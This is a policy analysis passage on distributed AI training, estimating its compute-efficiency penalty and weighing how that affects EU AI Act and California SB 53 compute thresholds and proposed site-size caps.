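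They also found that gains don't simply multiply. Multiplying the individually measured gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but actually combining the changes gave 7.9-fold. A large distributed run would combine many replicas with long intervals, compressed updates and overlapping communication, so multiplying their separately measured penalties could give an estimate that is much too high or too low.

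Gundlach and colleagues also have to extrapolate. Their models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and their figures for 2023 assume that the measured exponents hold over several further orders of magnitude of compute. They acknowledge that more extensive tuning of the LSTM might narrow the gap. Their work is therefore better evidence that multipliers can depend on scale than of how large any particular multiplier becomes.

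### What the larger runs confirm

Supporters of distributed training can point to larger runs that have also worked. Two replicas beat data-parallel training at 10 billion parameters, and four came within 0.3% of it. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found similar text scores for eight replicas and data-parallel training at 5 and 9 billion parameters. It also tested a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only part of the network, as many frontier models do. That model had 2.8 billion active parameters and averaged 67.9 on text benchmarks and 55.1 on image benchmarks when trained with eight replicas, against 68.4 and 54.9 with data-parallel training.

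Developers have also finished larger runs over the internet. In December 2025, Epoch AI listed the largest as INTELLECT-1, Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research. These runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest centralised runs, but Epoch AI concluded that training at frontier scale over the internet is likely to be technically feasible. Covenant-72B has since reached 72 billion parameters.

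I think this is good evidence that the method doesn't break down altogether above a few billion parameters, but much weaker evidence of how much compute is lost. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B had no matched centralised run, and the benchmark comparisons at 5 and 9 billion parameters are too noisy to distinguish a q of 0.9 from one of 1.1.

Success with eight replicas is also weak evidence that larger numbers will work. When the Google DeepMind team doubled the count to 16 for a 2-billion-parameter model, the text average barely changed, from 54.4 to 54.5, but the image average fell from 37.6 to 33.6. They expect larger models and longer runs to reduce this loss. That is plausible given the trend at eight replicas, but they didn't train a larger model with 16 replicas.

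### An experiment that would narrow the range

The most useful missing run is DiLoCo with eight replicas at 10 billion parameters. The existing fits make clearly different predictions for it:

| Assumption | Predicted loss, 8 replicas | q against data-parallel training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate power laws | 2.090 | 1.0 |
| Gap stays at 0.025, as at 2.4 billion parameters | 2.115 | 0.70 |
| Joint power law | 2.137 | 0.52 |

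The predictions start from the measured losses for data-parallel training and one-replica DiLoCo. The predictions differ by more than 0.02, about five times the likely noise in the gap between two runs. Each run would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of what INTELLECT-1 used. Charles and colleagues have already trained models of this size with one, two and four replicas.

Predicted settings would undermine the test, because the one-replica loss at 10 billion parameters differed by 0.017 between two ways of choosing them. The test would need at least a small sweep for each method. Trying three learning rates and two batch sizes per method would make 12 runs and take about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used for Covenant-72B. Repeating each method's best run with a new random seed would add two runs.

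Runs of a 10-billion-parameter model with 16, 32 and 64 replicas would show whether the steep losses in small models persist at that size. If the 64-replica run still needed seven times the compute of a centralised run, forecasts with thousands of full replicas would look very poor, but they would look much better if it needed only two or three times as much.

A matched pair at 30 billion parameters would then show whether the gap is still shrinking. Training both models would take about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP without a sweep. A trillion-parameter run would use about 1,100 times as much compute as either model, so the pair couldn't establish q at that scale. It could probably rule out one of the two forecasts, 1.9 or 0.14.

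## Using multipliers in compute thresholds and site-size caps

Regulators already attach duties to training runs above a certain number of FLOP, and some proposals would also limit how much computing power one site may hold without supervision. To work out how such rules affect distributed training, an analyst needs a value of q for dozens or hundreds of sites, and nobody has measured one at frontier scale. Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, made the fullest attempt to estimate it. The model and a public simulator appeared in May 2026 with *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

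### From raw to effective compute in the MIRI model

The model starts with the operations that the chips perform for training, C_raw = 6ND, and discounts them twice:

C_local = C_raw × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_local is the centralised compute that would be worth as much as the distributed run, so η plays the part of q. Like 6ND, it leaves out idle time. The second factor, χ, corrects for models that train on too many or too few tokens for their size. The first factor is itself a product:

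η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- **Synchronisation interval (η_H).** The formula is 1 − α log₁₀(H), where α shrinks as models grow. For a 250-billion-parameter model α is about 0.05, so merging every 50 steps costs roughly 9% of the compute.
- **Compression (η_comp).** Sites shrink their updates before sending them, which makes the updates slightly inaccurate. The default is 150-fold compression at a cost of 1%.
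- **Replica divergence (η_rep).** This covers the loss from averaging replicas that have drifted apart. It grows with the number of replicas and shrinks with model size, and it ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 in the runs that Rahman modelled.
- **Activation compression (η_act).** Several sites can share one replica, with each site holding some of the model's layers and passing its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. Compressing those results loses some quality. When every site holds a whole replica, this factor is 1.

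The table shows five of the modelled runs. Each node is a small site with the computing power of about 16 high-end Nvidia chips. Raw FLOP equal C_local divided by η.

| Nodes | Raw FLOP | η | C_local | χ | C_quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.60 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.96 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 34 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.37 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
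| 101 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.26 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 625 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

Most of the loss comes from replica divergence. The 34-node run merges every 19 steps, which reduces its effective compute by about 6%, and compression reduces it by about 1%. The remaining loss implies a replica factor of about 0.40.

The overtraining correction becomes large because a site's memory limits model size, so beyond some point an extra site adds tokens without allowing a bigger model. The 34-node run uses about 7 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla formula recommends for its 160 billion parameters, and the 101-node run uses 21 times the recommended number. After both discounts, the 101-node run's effective compute is less than a tenth of the operations it performs.

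### How far the calibration reaches

Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to published experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. Covenant-72B, the largest published distributed run, used about a hundredth of the compute of the largest modelled runs. Rahman considers the finding that distributed runs can pass the existing compute thresholds robust, but describes the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP as substantially uncertain. For example, replacing the best guess for activation compression with a conservative one cuts C_quality at 2,000 nodes by 49% when a replica spans eight sites.

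The overtraining correction is also uncertain because it relies on the Chinchilla formula. Rahman notes that the formula's errors could go in either direction at scales beyond the runs it was fitted to.

The next table compares η with the simpler extrapolations. Its first three rows assume that q falls as a fixed power of the number of sites, starting from the three published or calculated penalties for eight replicas.

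| Source of q | 2 sites | 34 sites | 101 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1.26 at 8 replicas (local slope) | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Penalty of 1.5 (Epoch AI) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Penalty of 1.63 (joint power law) | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| MIRI model | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The MIRI figures are the lowest in every column, although they are for models of 91 to 160 billion parameters, where the replica penalty is supposed to be smaller. They look moderate next to the small-model experiments with many replicas. In the 512-million-parameter runs, q was 0.14 with 64 replicas for Horoi and colleagues, and 0.06 to 0.62 with 96 replicas for Belilovsky and colleagues, depending on the inner optimiser. A single value of 0.26 for about 100 sites falls inside that range, but it gives little indication of which optimiser a developer would use.

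### Factors that cannot exceed 1

Every factor in η lies between 0 and 1, so the model can't represent a distributed run that beats its baseline. The larger two-replica runs by Charles and colleagues beat their baselines, with a q slightly above 1. The MIRI model gives 0.80 for two nodes training a 91-billion-parameter model.

A cap of 1 is easier to defend if the baseline is single-replica DiLoCo. But relative to that baseline, two replicas had a q of about 0.95 at 2.4 billion parameters and at least matched it at 10 billion. The model's 20% loss at two nodes is too high on either comparison, unless performance worsens between 10 and 91 billion parameters.

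A related problem is that the interval formula gives no penalty at H = 1 (merging at every step) and a growing penalty as H increases. But H = 1 was the worst setting that Charles and colleagues tried, so the real penalty doesn't start at zero and rise steadily.

### Multiplying losses that depend on each other

Multiplying the factors is valid only if none of the losses depends on the others. The merge interval and the number of replicas do interact. A single replica has no others to drift from, however long the interval, and replicas that merge frequently have little time to drift apart, even if there are many of them.

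The simulator seems to include some of this interaction. Rahman lists two otherwise similar 34-node runs, one merging every 19 steps and the other every 20. Their η values, 0.3698 and 0.3639, differ by 1.6%, but the interval formula accounts for only about 0.1%. The replica factor must therefore also depend on H, and the model may count part of the same drift twice.

The model's η is surprisingly high at short merge intervals. It is 0.42 for a run with 2,880 nodes that merges every 3 steps, against 0.15 for 625 nodes that merge every 19. The larger run has more than twice as many replicas, even if each of them spans two nodes. Frequent merging helped the 178-million-parameter model of Belilovsky and colleagues much less, recovering only about a sixth of the gap. It could help more at 180 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that it does.

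The overtraining correction depends on whether it is calculated before or after η is applied. Rahman calculates χ from the tokens the run processed and multiplies it by η. An analyst could instead apply η first and then calculate how overtrained a centralised run of size C_local would be. With the loss formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, this second method changes the correction for the 101-node run from 0.37 to about 0.68. C_quality rises from 7.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the run above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

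Rahman's order is probably closer to the truth. It roughly matches what happens if distribution adds the same amount to the loss regardless of run length. Charles and colleagues found something like that for up to four replicas, but extending it to a hundred is a guess.

There is also a case for leaving χ out. Centralised developers overtrain on purpose too, and Rahman accepts that C_quality is too pessimistic for modest overtraining. Applying χ to distributed runs but comparing them with centralised runs by plain FLOP count treats the two inconsistently.

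### Pessimism that suits a developer

Rahman describes the extrapolations as typically pessimistic. That suits the paper's main claim, since a distributed run that passes a threshold under pessimistic assumptions would also pass it under more optimistic ones. It also suits a developer who would rather buy too many chips than end up with a disappointing model.

A regulator that relies on a low multiplier may underestimate a run. For example, an agency might decide that 101-site runs need little attention because their effective compute is 26% of the operations performed. If a developer's optimiser raises the multiplier q to 0.62, the run has 2.4 times the effective compute the agency assumed. The simulator's assumptions have already become more favourable to distributed training once, when Rahman raised its default compression from 16-fold to 150-fold after Covenant-72B compressed its updates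 146-fold with almost no loss.

Some assumptions instead overstate what a distributed developer could do. One is that the developer can find enough good text for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and more without repeating any, which means tens of trillions of unique tokens. Another is that all sites finish each round together. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a distributed developer could do, and a regulator who wants an upper bound has to calculate one separately, using the most favourable measured value of each factor.

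### What the laws count

Two laws now in force use compute thresholds, and both count operations performed. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

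The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers estimate training compute with either of two formulas. The first multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, and the second is 6ND. Because the first includes utilisation, neither formula counts the time chips spend waiting for slow links. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, and an estimate may be off by up to 30%.

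Under the guidelines, when a developer creates a model by merging or averaging weights, the compute behind all of those weights counts, so a DiLoCo run with eight replicas has to report the operations of all eight. The guidelines contain no discount for lost quality and no correction for overtraining. In one of their worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters is trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter, and all 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP count toward the total. Exploratory experiments don't count if they help only through what people learn from them, so a developer's sweeps for good DiLoCo settings would mostly be excluded.

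California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold. The enacted text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The definition does not depend on the model's performance. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

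Neither law bans a run above its threshold, and neither uses effective compute. Even raw compute is hard to check. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes the need for standardised estimates and the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs.

### Over the line in operations and under it in capability

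A distributed run exceeds the legal threshold in raw compute but not in effective compute when its raw compute lies between the threshold and the threshold divided by q. For a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, this range is 1.0 to 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP if q is 0.79, and it extends to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the MIRI figure for 34 nodes.

The 34-node run in the MIRI model is at the top of that range. It performs 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold for the AI Act's presumption. Its local-equivalent compute only just reaches 10²⁵, and it falls to 6.4 × 10²⁴ after the overtraining correction.

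Rahman compares the legal thresholds with C_local, which makes them look harder to reach than they are. The paper gives a 34-node run as reaching the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP, but by the Commission's method of counting, about 13 such nodes would be enough. For SB 53, the paper gives a 4,706-node run, but its 625-node run already performs 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, two and a half times the threshold, at about a ninth of the hardware cost. As written, the laws therefore cover much smaller distributed runs than the paper implies.

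At eight replicas, the difference between raw and effective compute is smaller than the Commission's margin for error. The penalty calculated from the runs of Charles and colleagues is 26%, and the margin is 30%.

Writing q into the law would create a different problem, because whether a run is in scope can depend on which estimate of q is used. An eight-site run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if q is 0.79, which keeps it above the threshold. It falls below the threshold with Epoch AI's q of 0.67 (9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or the joint power law's 0.61 (8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP). A developer would choose the baseline that gives the lowest figure, and each of the three has a respectable source.

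Discounting compute for losses from distributed training would also be odd without a matching increase for efficiency gains. If an outer optimiser doubles the effective compute of a centralised run, as in some of Kallusky and colleagues' results, a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵, but its actual compute is still below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Changes in training methods can matter far more than that. Epoch AI and writers on Google DeepMind's policy newsletter point to OpenAI's o1-high, which scored 77% on a set of hard science questions where GPT-4o scored 48%. They think o1-high was probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. They also note that compute spent on a larger "teacher" model, whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate, is usually not counted. The Commission's guidelines explicitly exclude it.

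They still see good reasons to count raw operations. Developers decide roughly how much compute to allocate before training begins, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and it is comparable between companies. An effective-compute multiplier has none of these advantages, because it can only be calculated after the run has finished, and only by comparison with a matched centralised run. SB 53 in effect favours simple measures for the same reasons. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend changes. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition.

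Evidence about q could affect how the EU classifies a model. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission accepts benchmark forecasts "based on scaling analyses" as part of the case. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

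A low q would rarely be a provider's best argument, however. The provider's model is compared with the most advanced models of the day, and a model trained centrally with 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer among them. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 34-node run has about a nineteenth of that in raw operations and a fiftieth in local-equivalent compute. A provider who can show that its model is that far behind has little need to argue about the baseline for DiLoCo.

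### Ten sites' worth of compute under a cap

Thresholds apply to a whole run, while a site-size cap limits each location. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement that combines the two. As Rahman summarises it, the agreement would ban pre-training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require registration and monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An earlier US executive order, in force until January 2025, required companies to report very large clusters.

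Suppose a rule limits each site to K operations during a run, and a developer uses n sites at their limit. The raw compute is nK, and the effective compute is

C_eff = n × K × q(n)

Without a quality penalty, ten sites at the per-site cap K give an effective compute of 10K. If q falls as a power of the number of sites, q(n) = n^(−s), then C_eff = K × n^(1−s), and reaching T times the cap takes T^(1/(1−s)) sites. Epoch AI's figures correspond to an s of 0.195, so reaching 10K takes 10^1.24, or 17 to 18 sites. Under the joint power law, s is 0.236 and reaching 10K takes about 20 sites.

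| Penalty at 8 sites | Sites for 10K | Sites for 100K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| 1.26 (local slope) | 13 | 180 |
| 1.5 (Epoch AI) | 17 to 18 | 310 |
| 1.63 (joint power law) | 20 | 410 |

The penalty means a developer needs more sites to get around the cap, but it doesn't limit total effective compute, because each additional site adds some under any of these power laws. On Epoch AI's figures, the eighteenth site contributes a little under half of K, which may still be worth having. If the cap were halved, the developer would need 2.4 times as many sites to reach the same effective compute, instead of twice as many without the penalty.

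Other curves have a ceiling. In the 512-million-parameter runs of Horoi and colleagues, the number of replicas times q is 8.5 at 16 replicas, 9.9 at 32 and 9.0 at 64, so the effective compute of plain DiLoCo stayed just under that of ten sites. If frontier models behaved the same way, a cap on site size would by itself limit effective compute to about ten times the cap.

That would be risky to count on. In those runs, adding replicas left each one with less data per step. A developer adding sites under a cap would gain total compute with each site, and could use it for a larger model and a bigger batch. Both should help, and so should a better inner optimiser.

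Fast links between sites remove most of the penalty. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The sites exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary data-parallel training, so replicas don't drift and q is 1. Synchronising takes about 0.22 seconds per step, compared with roughly 5 seconds of computing, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most 5 days. With a 5% loss of time, it would take 11 sites to match the compute of ten sites that lose no time.

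A regulator who sets a cap should therefore start with q = 1 and treat any lower value as a margin of safety. Suppose it instead allowed 17 sites because it estimated that they had the effective compute of ten. If the true q were 0.9, they would have the effective compute of more than 15.

### What a threefold penalty costs

If q is one-third, training the same model takes three times as many operations. A 100-day run would take 300 days on the same chips, and finishing it in 100 days would take three times as many chips and three times the electricity.

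Rahman estimates that reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of local-equivalent compute over 100-megabit links costs about three times as much as centralised training. The 34-node configuration needs $30.7 million of hardware, so centralised training would need roughly $10 million, a difference of about $20 million. That would matter to a start-up, but a large technology company or a government could easily afford it.

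The same ratio is far more expensive at the frontier. In the 10-gigawatt example, Epoch AI estimates that the servers would cost over $150 billion and the data centres about $90 billion. Tripling that would add some $480 billion, while the fibre network that avoids the penalty costs about $410 million, less than a thousandth as much. A company that can afford a run of this size would buy the fibre, so large quality penalties are mainly a problem for developers who can't or won't build fast links.

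### The same penalty in months

The penalty becomes a delay when divided by the speed at which compute grows. If training compute grows g-fold per year, a developer whose budget keeps pace needs

t = ln(1/q) / ln(g) years

to afford the extra operations. Epoch AI puts recent growth in frontier training compute at about fivefold per year. A threefold penalty is then ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68 years, which is a little over eight months.

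The table compares that with two other cases built from Rahman's growth rates. One is today's combined progress in chips, spending and training methods, about 14-fold per year. The other is the slower growth that might follow a strict international agreement, with annual gains of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in spending, or about 1.6-fold combined.

| Compute penalty | Compute growing 5-fold a year | All progress, 14-fold a year | Restricted growth, 1.6-fold a year |
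|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 2 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 3 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 5 months | 27 months |
| 6 | 13 months | 8 months | 44 months |

The penalty delays a distributed developer for much longer when progress is slow. Five months is a short delay, but 27 months is longer than the two years Rahman treats as the practical limit for a single run under such an agreement. The slow-growth column assumes that a distributed developer benefits fully from better training methods. Growth in hardware and spending alone would take more than a decade to make up a threefold penalty.

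These delays assume a developer starts level with the frontier. Projects that pool computers over the internet start about a thousandfold behind, though Epoch AI found that their runs were growing 20-fold a year. If their growth and the frontier's both continued at current rates, catching up in raw FLOP would take about five and a half years. These projects gain on the frontier by a factor of four each year, so a threefold quality penalty would add nine or ten months and a sixfold penalty about 15. Epoch AI doubts that they will assemble frontier amounts of compute this decade, and the quality penalty is the smaller part of the reason.

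### Whether the penalty helps enforcement

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that distributed training poses little threat to compute rules, partly because of its efficiency loss. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even across several locations, so governments have few firms to watch. Those firms' chip purchases are easy to track however many buildings the chips end up in.

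A quality penalty strengthens this argument because it increases the number of chips a developer must obtain. For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, a penalty of three is equivalent to losing two-thirds of them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* similarly concludes that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute without reducing the amount they need. Rahman is more worried, but also describes the extra cost as economically unpalatable at present.

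The article in Transformer adds that AI companies still try to build giant single sites, despite the difficulty of powering them, which suggests that the loss from splitting a run is substantial. This is weak evidence about q, because a company could have a q of 1 across 23 sites and still prefer one campus for other reasons. Epoch AI lists several, including simpler engineering, fewer permits and the freedom to adopt training methods that need heavy communication.

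However, a threefold penalty is modest compared with the differences in resources between developers. It stops only developers with enough compute for the centralised run but less than three times that amount. Rahman concludes that it does not substantially limit feasibility, and the cap example supports this, since seven to ten extra small sites are enough to cover the penalty on a ten-site run. The developers with the most chips can also most easily buy fast links and avoid the penalty.

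The two sides mostly disagree about who is doing the training. For a volunteer network or a small company, the penalty adds to an already severe chip shortage and can make a large run infeasible. A state or a major technology company can plan for the penalty, and a site-size cap that relies on it would probably fail against them.

A rule on the total compute of a run doesn't depend on the penalty in this way. Suppose each site may perform at most 10²⁴ operations and the European threshold of 10²⁵ applies to the whole run. If every site uses its full allowance, the eleventh takes the total past the threshold whatever q is, even though the effective compute is then only about 7 × 10²⁴ on Epoch AI's figures. The regulator would still have to find out that the eleven sites are training the same model, and knowing q wouldn't help with that.
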